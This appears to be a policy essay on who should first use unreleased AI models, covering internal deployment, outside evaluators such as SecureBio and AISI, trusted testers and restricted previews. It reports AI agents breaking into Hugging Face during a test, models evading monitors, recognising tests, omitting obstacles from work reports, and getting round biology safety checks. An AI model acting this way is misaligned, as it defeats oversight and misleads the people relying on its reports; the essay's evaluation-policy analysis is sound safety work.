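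In July 2026, a week before OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, agents it was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Like the posting on GitHub, the attack happened during a test rather than staff use. But both happened before any release, and employees who use such agents for real work may have to give them more access than a test requires.

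A less obvious danger is that a model corrupts the research it is helping with. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, covers this possibility. A model could alter the results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Its contributions might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures of later models. Customers rarely give a model the chance to do this, but an AI developer's staff do whenever they use it to build its successor.

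Staff may also get a model before outsiders have finished testing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers about this for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One developer said that all outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming (a model hiding its aims from the people who oversee it) and cyber-offence had come before broad internal deployment. Another said that its outside safety tests finished only after employees were already using the model widely.

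Companies may never release some models beyond their own staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that serving the public would use up scarce computing power. Ten interviewees thought financial pressure would push towards public release.

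Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the researchers recruited some of them because they had written about the subject. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for its ability to help improve AI, so companies do not always keep such models internal. If a company did, its employees would be the only users. They would no longer be lead units, since no later users would benefit from what they found, and few outsiders would be able to check on them.

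The argument that internal use is the riskiest stage applies mainly to agents that can act without permission, and it gets stronger as they become more capable. Some other risks are greater after release. People outside the company who want help with a crime usually can't use the model until then, and flawed personal advice harms far more people once the model is public.

### Safeguards for internal use

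The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered development as well as release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls on employees' use of the model. OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints and tightened control over who could access them. Employees could use an Astra model only after it passed alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI then restricted deployment for a period before making the model more widely available to employees as a coding agent. Monitoring covers all internal work in which an Astra model uses tools, and it pages a human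 who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply until it met the requirements.

OpenAI now divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This treats giving a model to employees as a release in its own right, which someone has to approve or refuse. Developers of capable agents would do well to copy this.

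Employees can also find problems with the safeguards before outside users do, if both groups work under the same ones. Staff who work under different controls learn little about how well the public ones perform or how often they interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI based its monitoring of outside Astra users on its internal system. According to Mowshowitz, the controls on internal use of the GPT-6.2 models also resemble those on external use.

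The monitoring may become less reliable, however. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded during certain sabotage tasks. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so an employee who reads only the final report could miss them. Models that evade monitors when told to may not do so unprompted, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Still, the long-running model was open about what it was doing, and a developer can't count on the next one to be.

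### Internal use and the law

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. An agent that posts a company's research on a public website is far below that threshold. Each developer writes its own framework, and the law does not prescribe which tests a model must pass before employees use it.

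According to Pistillo, it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. The argument that it does starts from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service. The Act defines this to include supplying a system for one's own use in the Union, so a developer that gives its Dublin office an unreleased agent could fall under the Act. Article 2(1) also covers deployers located in the Union and systems whose output is used there, so the Act might apply to staff in San Francisco if people in the Union use what their agent produces.

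Two exemptions support the opposite view. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Much therefore depends on whether employees are testing a model or using it, and in most early-access programmes they do both. Pistillo argues that these provisions can be read as complementary if their terms are given their most plausible meaning.

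The case for the research exemption may be stronger for internal uses with unusual risks than for those with ordinary ones. A company would struggle to argue that an agent sorting job applications serves only scientific research. It has a better argument for an agent that only designs the next model, although people can dispute whether commercial product development counts as science. Many safety researchers worry most about this second use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, but Pistillo finds that the Code refers to internal deployment only indirectly. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, a developer with staff in the EU shouldn't assume that calling an internal release a test exempts it.

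### How employees score on the four measures

Employees are fairly representative of people who will use a model for programming, research and long office projects, but of almost no one else. If employees don't complain about a model, that is almost no evidence that it will work well for children, lonely users or speakers of languages that few employees know.

Employees can absorb a model's bad answers better than any other group, since they know the risk and their employer pays for the lost time. But if the model is an agent that can reach the internet or alter the company's research, outsiders and later users would bear some of the harm without having agreed to it. Such an agent should have to pass tests before even a few employees can use it, and it should then work under monitoring that can stop it.

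Few groups give better feedback than employees, at least on the defects employees notice, because they have complete logs and direct contact with the model's makers. The developer should also have someone review the logs, because employees have grown used to the model and may read only its final report.

Employees' greatest weakness as first users is their exposure to commercial pressure. Their pay and their colleagues' plans depend on the launch, and the Bard case suggests that even blunt warnings can fail to stop a launch when managers are in a hurry. Employees should be able to stop a release by reporting a serious defect, but a release should always require more than their approval.

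## Outside researchers and independent evaluators

Outside testers usually hold no shares in the developer, and a late launch doesn't hurt their colleagues. Some also have expertise that few of the developer's employees have. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help someone do harm, and a professional attacker keeps trying to break a safeguard after a hundred failed attempts.

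These outsiders get access in different ways. Contracted evaluators are private organisations that agree terms with a developer, such as METR, SecureBio (which studies the misuse of biology) and Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in models). Government institutes also depend on agreements with developers, but they can test in classified settings and call on experts from other agencies. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Academics and other independent researchers may apply to a developer with a project, and the developer chooses whom to accept.

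### Defects that need an expert or an attacker

Ordinary use may never include an attacker's trick or a biologist's question, so the developer has to ask someone to test the model with them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology. Human experts score 21.6%. Hardly any employee or customer would ask such questions, and most could not tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

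Some tests also take longer to prepare than other early users would spend. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that a model solved it "the first time we used it". AISI also saw the OpenAI models do original security research, which it had not seen models do before. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model has solved the hardest problem available, the evaluator can't tell how much harder a problem it could solve, which limits the test.

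Results like these reveal little about ordinary use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how they perform in public. The network also had no human defenders. Evaluators choose prompts for their danger or difficulty, not for how often people send them. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. That is a serious weakness, but we can't estimate the number of harmful answers per day without knowing how often people make such requests. The same model answered 99% of the safe prompts, which is reassuring for biology students, but the test did not cover requests on other subjects, such as help with a divorce.

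A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card, as quoted on thezvi, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's comparison with real use showed that the model will not necessarily behave better in the test.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, all based on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. The model itself can refuse requests, and separate classifiers can block dangerous exchanges whether or not the model would have refused. Some versions had both safeguards, some had only the model's refusals, and one, which OpenAI has not released, had neither.

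One SecureBio benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, contains requests for help getting round a safety check in biology. The first version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and then went on helping. SecureBio notes that this help could still be applied to the dangerous original.

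After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version without classifiers that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
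| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

SecureBio could find the defect only because it had a version without classifiers. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request, so a tester would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect the model. The model's own refusals are the remaining protection when attackers get past classifiers with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), as sometimes happens, or when developers switch classifiers off for trusted customers, as they sometimes do.

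Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifiers once in 50 attempts (an invented figure) and has no effect on the model itself. The early version complied with 98% of the requests that reached it, so it would have given harmful help about once in 51 attempts. With the classifiers off, it would have done so in nearly every attempt. Testing without a safeguard can therefore reveal in a few dozen requests a defect that might otherwise take thousands to find.

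The timing also mattered, because SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on the fifth day of its access, which left time for OpenAI to change the model and for SecureBio to test it again. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If SecureBio had waited until the final report to share those findings, OpenAI would have had one working day to fix the model or postpone the launch.

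A perfect score on the same benchmark doesn't prove that the updated model refuses other similarly dangerous requests, because a developer could, in principle, train a model to pass one test. SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping some tasks entirely private, giving developers only summary scores, and forbidding them to train on its evaluations.

### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so the entries may contain errors. SecureBio's own dates for its access to GPT-5.5, 2 to 9 April 2026, match those in the compilation. For o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree if the 15 are working days. The last row of the table comes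 from SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the other rows come from the compilation.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
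| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days to the final report |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote for their own work, at least 20 business days is often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the periods in the table is that long, although METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release. Many developers disclose no period, so these cases may not be typical.

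An evaluator given too little time may have nothing to report. Apollo received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment. Apollo's decision was honest, since a less scrupulous evaluator might have run its old tests and reported that it had found nothing.

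### Other terms that decide what a test is worth

Evaluators need the right checkpoint as well as enough time. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, to judge the product, and another without safety filters or safety training, to judge what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards.

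Evaluators of agents need complete logs too. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. Google gave its outside testers less than this in 2024. They had "black-box" access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, meaning that they could send prompts and see the results but not look inside the model. If a model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator should see that as well, since it may show that the model suspects a test. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so reasoning that doesn't mention one isn't proof that the model behaved naturally.

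The right to publish lets an evaluator report findings that the developer would rather keep quiet. Under SecureBio's practices for applying AEF-1, the evaluator chooses its methods and controls its public report. The developer sees the report first and can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that would help someone cause harm, and states whether any omission affects its conclusions. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, similarly recommends being open about methods and keeping hazardous details secret.

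Payment is a more familiar problem. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement it used. It never accepts funding that depends on the result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. A common fund would keep an evaluator from depending on one company's fee, but that company could still refuse access next time, and an evaluator of unreleased models can do little without it.

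### Researchers who apply

A developer that invites applications may hear from experts it would not have thought to contract. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* announced such a programme in December 2024. Safety and security researchers could propose new evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause serious harm. OpenAI suggested they focus on dangers that widely used models did not yet pose. It said the programme was "not a replacement" for its formal testing.

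OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), dated 20 December, covered models including o3-mini. Applications closed three weeks later, after Christmas and New Year. Researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. OpenAI could review their prompts to enforce the terms and could end access without notice.

The terms did not require researchers to give any feedback. This left them free to do their own work, but OpenAI could not count on receiving any reports, whereas a contracted evaluator normally agrees to deliver one. The restriction to safety research also meant that participants could not use the model for everyday tasks and report what annoyed them. A developer could keep the open application and add a small obligation, such as a one-page report of anything unexpected before the release date. It should also promise access for a fixed period, subject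 to security, because few academics will plan a month of experiments around a model they may lose at any time.

### Governments as early testers

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major US developers were now taking part. Participation was voluntary, and the centre had no permanent basis in law.

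Outsiders have since learned less about what the centre finds. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to AP. The centre has no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it by the time CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. So when people learn that the US government tested a model before release, they can't find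 out what the test required or how the model did.

AISI still publishes, but it can't be sure of getting access to new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain US organisations. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI included AISI's work on alignment and monitoring in the model's system card.

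A government institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to the model. Even when it keeps access, it may have to wait for another government to finish its evaluation, and the developer may not delay the launch to make up for the wait. A developer that wants a government's opinion should also contract a private evaluator to test for the same risks.

### Should outsiders have the same access as employees?

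*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for equal access, mainly because outside safety researchers will fall behind if employees can use a much better model. Its guess is that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. A fixed delay puts outsiders further behind as progress accelerates. In one projection that the essay uses, the best model of June 2028 multiplies the speed of software research by 2.8, and a model three months older multiplies it by 2. By May 2029 the multipliers are 1,700 and 84. These figures are speculative, and according to the essay, they probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work.

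A commenter on the essay distinguishes between using a model to speed up research and studying the model itself. People looking for defects need the second kind of access, and the commenter would let them train the model further, examine its internal workings and write the beginning of its answers. Employees may have all of these tools, while an outsider with an ordinary account has few of them.

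According to the essay, safeguards are unlikely to hinder outsiders much, but several commenters reported that they already had. One called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for a group's research on controlling AI. Another said Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable without the model's strict restrictions on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR a safeguard-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its pre-release evaluation.

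The case against equal access rests on security and confidentiality. Anyone with access to an unreleased model is a possible target for spies and thieves, and a small research group may defend itself less well than a large company. Letting outsiders train a model can leak trade secrets and make misuse easier. A version without safeguards is more dangerous than the finished product if it is stolen. Developers also worry that one exception will lead to requests from everyone else. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and under secure conditions.

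Confidentiality can go too far. In the discussion of the essay, some commenters said evaluators were right to keep quiet about special access, because publicity could attract hackers and burden the developers. Others objected that an evaluator who kept quiet could not complain publicly when a developer refused it something it needed. The second group is right about evaluations that the public is meant to rely on. An evaluator can say which version it tested without revealing who holds the keys or where they keep them.

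The security objection to giving hundreds of researchers the same access as employees is strong, but it is much weaker for a few vetted evaluators who get deep access for a month, since the developer already trusts a far larger number of its own staff. A few evaluators are enough for the tests that need a model without safeguards. Because a small group shares blind spots, the developer can also give more applicants access to the version with full safeguards, where a leak would do less damage.

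### When to rely on outside testers

Outside testers represent the experts and attackers who make up a small and dangerous part of the later public. They should have the main say on whether a safeguard would survive a determined opponent, but almost none on whether the model suits a lonely teenager or an accountant. Within their field, their feedback is better than any other group's. For OpenAI, SecureBio measured a failure, compared the result with earlier models and tested again after the repair, which few employees or customers could have done.

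Outside researchers and evaluators know the risks they are taking, and their tests don't normally involve anyone's customers. But a capable agent can reach people outside the test if its sandbox fails, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An evaluator that can't contain such an agent should not receive it without safeguards, however good its scientists are.

Outside testers face less commercial pressure than employees do, but they still face some. A private evaluator needs the developer to invite it back, and a government institute has to please ministers or a president. The best protection is to agree on the terms before anyone knows the results. These should include about four weeks of access to both the release candidate and a version without safeguards, complete logs, and the right to publish. If an evaluator runs out of time or declines to give an opinion, the developer should record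 the risk as untested and, if the risk is serious, postpone the release until someone has tested it.

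## Invited power users and vetted partners as trusted testers

Trusted testers use an unreleased model for their own work, whereas outside evaluators follow a test plan. A typical power user is a programmer who works with AI agents all day or someone who writes a popular newsletter, and a typical vetted partner is a security firm with a long record of reporting software flaws responsibly.

The developer trusts a power user's judgement and a vetted partner's conduct, but a tester can have one without the other. A YouTuber who is an excellent judge of code may be careless with security, and a defence contractor that guards the model perfectly may never report that it writes badly. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that trusted testers have tried a model unless the developer explains which kind it invited.

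### The testers of GPT-6.2 Astra

Several people who had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026 disliked it. They reported that it stalled, got caught in loops and gave accounts of its work that they couldn't follow. One of them sent OpenAI a letter during the testing period and later said the company had fixed some of the problems.

thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes one of the harshest verdicts, from Every, a 30-person company that reviews AI models and has a team with early access to them. Every's staff tried the model on their real work, including code, writing and design, and none of them loved it or went back to it. They found that it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole program, and they called its writing "a real step back". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, had described the writing as more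 direct and specific, with less filler.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the point on launch day. He wrote that the new models were very smart but that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with", and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. He had probably heard the complaints by then, and OpenAI had decided to address them after the launch.

Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, a Turkish report on the launch, mentions other early testers who saw cleaner code, more focused tests and fewer rounds of revision. This doesn't necessarily contradict Every, because they were changing existing projects, whereas Every was describing programs built from start to finish. A model can be good at changing existing code and still stop halfway through building a whole program. A developer that receives conflicting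 reviews should ask each tester what the task was before deciding whom to believe.

People who got the model at release were also divided. One user said it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another praised its answers as detailed, accurate and readable. A third found it unusable for mathematics at first because it refused his requests, but liked it after an update. If he is right about the update, some launch-week reviews describe a version that people no longer use.

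All of these reviews are anecdotes from people who chose to write about the model. We can't learn from them how many testers OpenAI invited or what the testers who didn't write about it thought. Every's 30 employees are also closer to one independent source than to 30, since they share projects and talk to one another about the tools they use.

The anecdotes are still useful because they may reveal problems that benchmarks miss. OpenAI's announcement reports record scores on tests of professional and scientific work, but Mowshowitz thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, a developer that relied on automatic grading would see only the improvement, and would need people using the model for real work to find the problems.

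### What OpenAI's own measurement adds

OpenAI's tests had found a related problem. According to its release-day system card, GPT-6.2 Astra left a known obstacle out of its final report in 22.28% of coding tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. An obstacle might be a test the model could not run or a file it could not open. A user who isn't told about it may think the work is finished.

Both the testers' reports and the measurement indicate that GPT-6.2 Astra gives poor accounts of its own work, which makes it less likely that the testers were merely used to another model's style. But the measurement provides no evidence about the stalling or the loops, and even on reporting, the two findings concern different defects, unreadable accounts and accounts that omit obstacles. Either defect can occur without the other. Users are more likely to complain about an unreadable account, but a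 readable one that omits an obstacle may do more damage.

A careful tester could confirm that the models leave out obstacles, but probably not that GPT-6.2 Astra does so twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. If a tester gave each model ten tasks like OpenAI's and the same rates applied, there would be a 92% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra left out an obstacle at least once and a 69% chance that GPT-6 Astra did. The tester would probably see the problem in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 170 tasks with each model. Power users are good at telling a developer that something is wrong, but the developer then has to measure how often it happens.

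The 22.28% isn't the rate in real use either, since OpenAI's models have tended to behave better there than in comparable tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) investigated why in six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

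If reports about obstacles show the same gap, GPT-6.2 Astra may omit fewer obstacles when reporting to customers than it did in the test. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is more reliable than either figure alone, but not fully reliable, because the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests and may have reacted to this one differently.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation, and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. The study appeared in August, before either Astra model came out, and counted only severe cases. Not all of its sessions contained an obstacle that the agent could have hidden. The true rate for GPT-6.2 Astra could be well below 22% and still be much too high for someone who delegates 50 tasks a week.

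OpenAI had recently treated a model's poor reporting on its own work as a reason not to release it. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the bar for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, so OpenAI may have considered it acceptable overall despite its reports. Still, a tester who had complained about those reports would have struggled to predict which model OpenAI would release.

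Jain also described a trade-off that may explain some of the stalling. She said a model should stay within its scope but not become lazy when it meets friction. A model that often stops to ask for permission is safer but more annoying. On a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. We can't tell from the reviews how much of the stalling was this kind of caution. A developer with the testers' logs could find out, and should do so before training the model to stop less often.

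### What an invitation is worth

A power user has good reasons to want to be invited again. Someone who reviews models for an audience can publish on launch day only with early access, and people pay most attention to reviews in the first few days. Testers may also save money. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), so a tester who generated 10 million a week would save $400 a week if the developer waived the charge. The developer may also feature the tester in its own publicity. A tester can favor the developer without lying, by trying the model on tasks that suit it or by mentioning a fault late in the review rather than at the start.

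Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* discusses Theo, a YouTuber whom OpenAI invited to test GPT-5 before its launch in August 2025. He loved the model, but many of his viewers hated it, and some called him a shill. Theo said this was because OpenAI had released a different version from the one he had tested. The blog's writer suspects that being at OpenAI and taking part in the launch had influenced Theo's impressions, though Theo sincerely believed it had not. The writer compares this with the excitement people feel at Apple's and Google's developer conferences, and admits to feeling it too.

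Both explanations could be right. A developer can check Theo's explanation by recording which checkpoint each tester used and giving some testers the final version before launch. It can't confirm or rule out Birchtree's explanation from one case, but it can reduce any influence on testers by keeping them away from launch events until they have filed their reports.

An enthusiastic review can still contain a useful defect report. In One Useful Thing's *GPT-5*, Ethan Mollick, who also had early access, called the model a big deal but described a problem with how it chose between its weaker and stronger versions. When he asked it to write code that draws an otter using a laptop on a plane, which is hard, it treated the request as easy about two-thirds of the time and produced a worse picture. An engineer could reproduce the problem from that description, but a developer that recorded the review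 only as positive would have missed it.

Mollick later criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz had never seen Every so negative about a leading developer's new model. An invitation therefore doesn't guarantee praise. Testers with an audience also have a reason to be frank, since readers who buy a bad product on their advice may stop reading. But we see only published reviews, so we can't tell how many testers softened their criticism or withheld it.

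A harsh review on launch day also comes too late to prevent anything. The letter OpenAI received during testing was more useful, because the company could still act on it and did fix some of the problems. Developers should ask every power user for a private report at least two weeks before the planned release, with transcripts of the worst failures. They should also guarantee testers invitations to the next two releases, whatever they write about this one. The people who choose the testers should not work in marketing, and some of the testers should be skilled users with no audience.

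The report should ask testers what they think of the model and also which model they used for their own work that week when they were free to choose. Every's answer was damning. People can misjudge how much a model helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did, so their choice doesn't prove quality either. But testers are less likely to use a bad tool all week to please its developer than to write something kind about it.

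### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

Vetted partners became prominent in 2026, as models got better at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, to a small group of partners at the request of the US government. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one individually. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

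Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback on them. This isn't a formal power of approval, but it has nearly the same effect if a company drops any name the government dislikes. On 2 June, the president had ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would show them powerful models up to 30 days before release. The scheme did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

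OpenAI expected to expand the list within a week and released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

| Model | First outside users | What the developer did or planned next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners | Released it to the public after 13 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | Declined to release it to the public |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of customers | Planned a wider release within days |
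| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security customers | Planned access for all approved customers of the same programme within weeks |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra comes from *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). The entry for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, comes from NDTV. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September.

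These restricted starts have two purposes that are easy to confuse. A developer may want vetted partners to find defects in the model, which is the work of a lead unit. Or it may want to give defenders time to repair their own software before attackers get a similar tool, which can succeed even if no partner reports a defect in the model.

NDTV's figures for GPT-6 Cyber are about the head start, since they count flaws in other people's software rather than in the model itself. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. It also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

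News reports from launch day can't include the defects that partners find later, so developers should publish how many defects partners reported, how many were fixed and how many remain when a preview ends. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether partners found no defects or didn't look for any.

### Why good conduct hides misuse

Vetting lowers the share of harmful requests, as intended, but this also gives the developer fewer examples of misuse to learn from. If, hypothetically, one person in 10,000 would try to misuse a new model, a release that reached a million people in its first week would include about 100 of them. A preview for 20 partners with 50 employees each would reach 1,000 people. A random group of that size from the public would have about a 10% chance of including even one person who would try to misuse the model, and vetting should lower that chance further.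 The developer could run this preview for a year without seeing a real attack on its safeguards.

Vetting matters more when anyone can apply, because people who want to misuse a model have the strongest reason to ask for it early. But a developer usually vets an organisation, not each employee who will use the model, and an attacker who steals an employee's password gets access without being vetted. The developer should therefore monitor its partners' use and be able to cut off one account without ending the whole preview.

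OpenAI attacked its own safeguards to learn how people would misuse GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than relying on partners to show it. Roytburg and Nolan report that it used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips for these attacks and planned two more weeks of attacks by people before the public launch. The preview limited the damage in the meantime. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio sent hostile requests that a bank or a telephone company would have had no reason to send, and found that the model complied when its classifiers were off.

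Vetted partners are better at finding the opposite fault, safeguards that block legitimate work. A security team makes many requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to exploit a flaw in its own server. If a classifier wrongly blocks one such request in 500, and each of 20 partners sends 1,000 a day, together they will get 40 false alarms a day, and they will complain because their work stops. OpenAI concedes that its checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, according to Bensinger.

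Testing with trusted partners works only if they have the same safeguards as the public will, and often they don't. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals on cybersecurity requests only for customers it had approved separately for Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised attack testing, according to a system card passage on thezvi. Monitoring and limits on the most dangerous help still applied. Those customers can do more of their work, but they learn little about how often the public version would block it. A developer that wants to know this should ask some partners to run the same requests through both versions.

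### The defenders left outside

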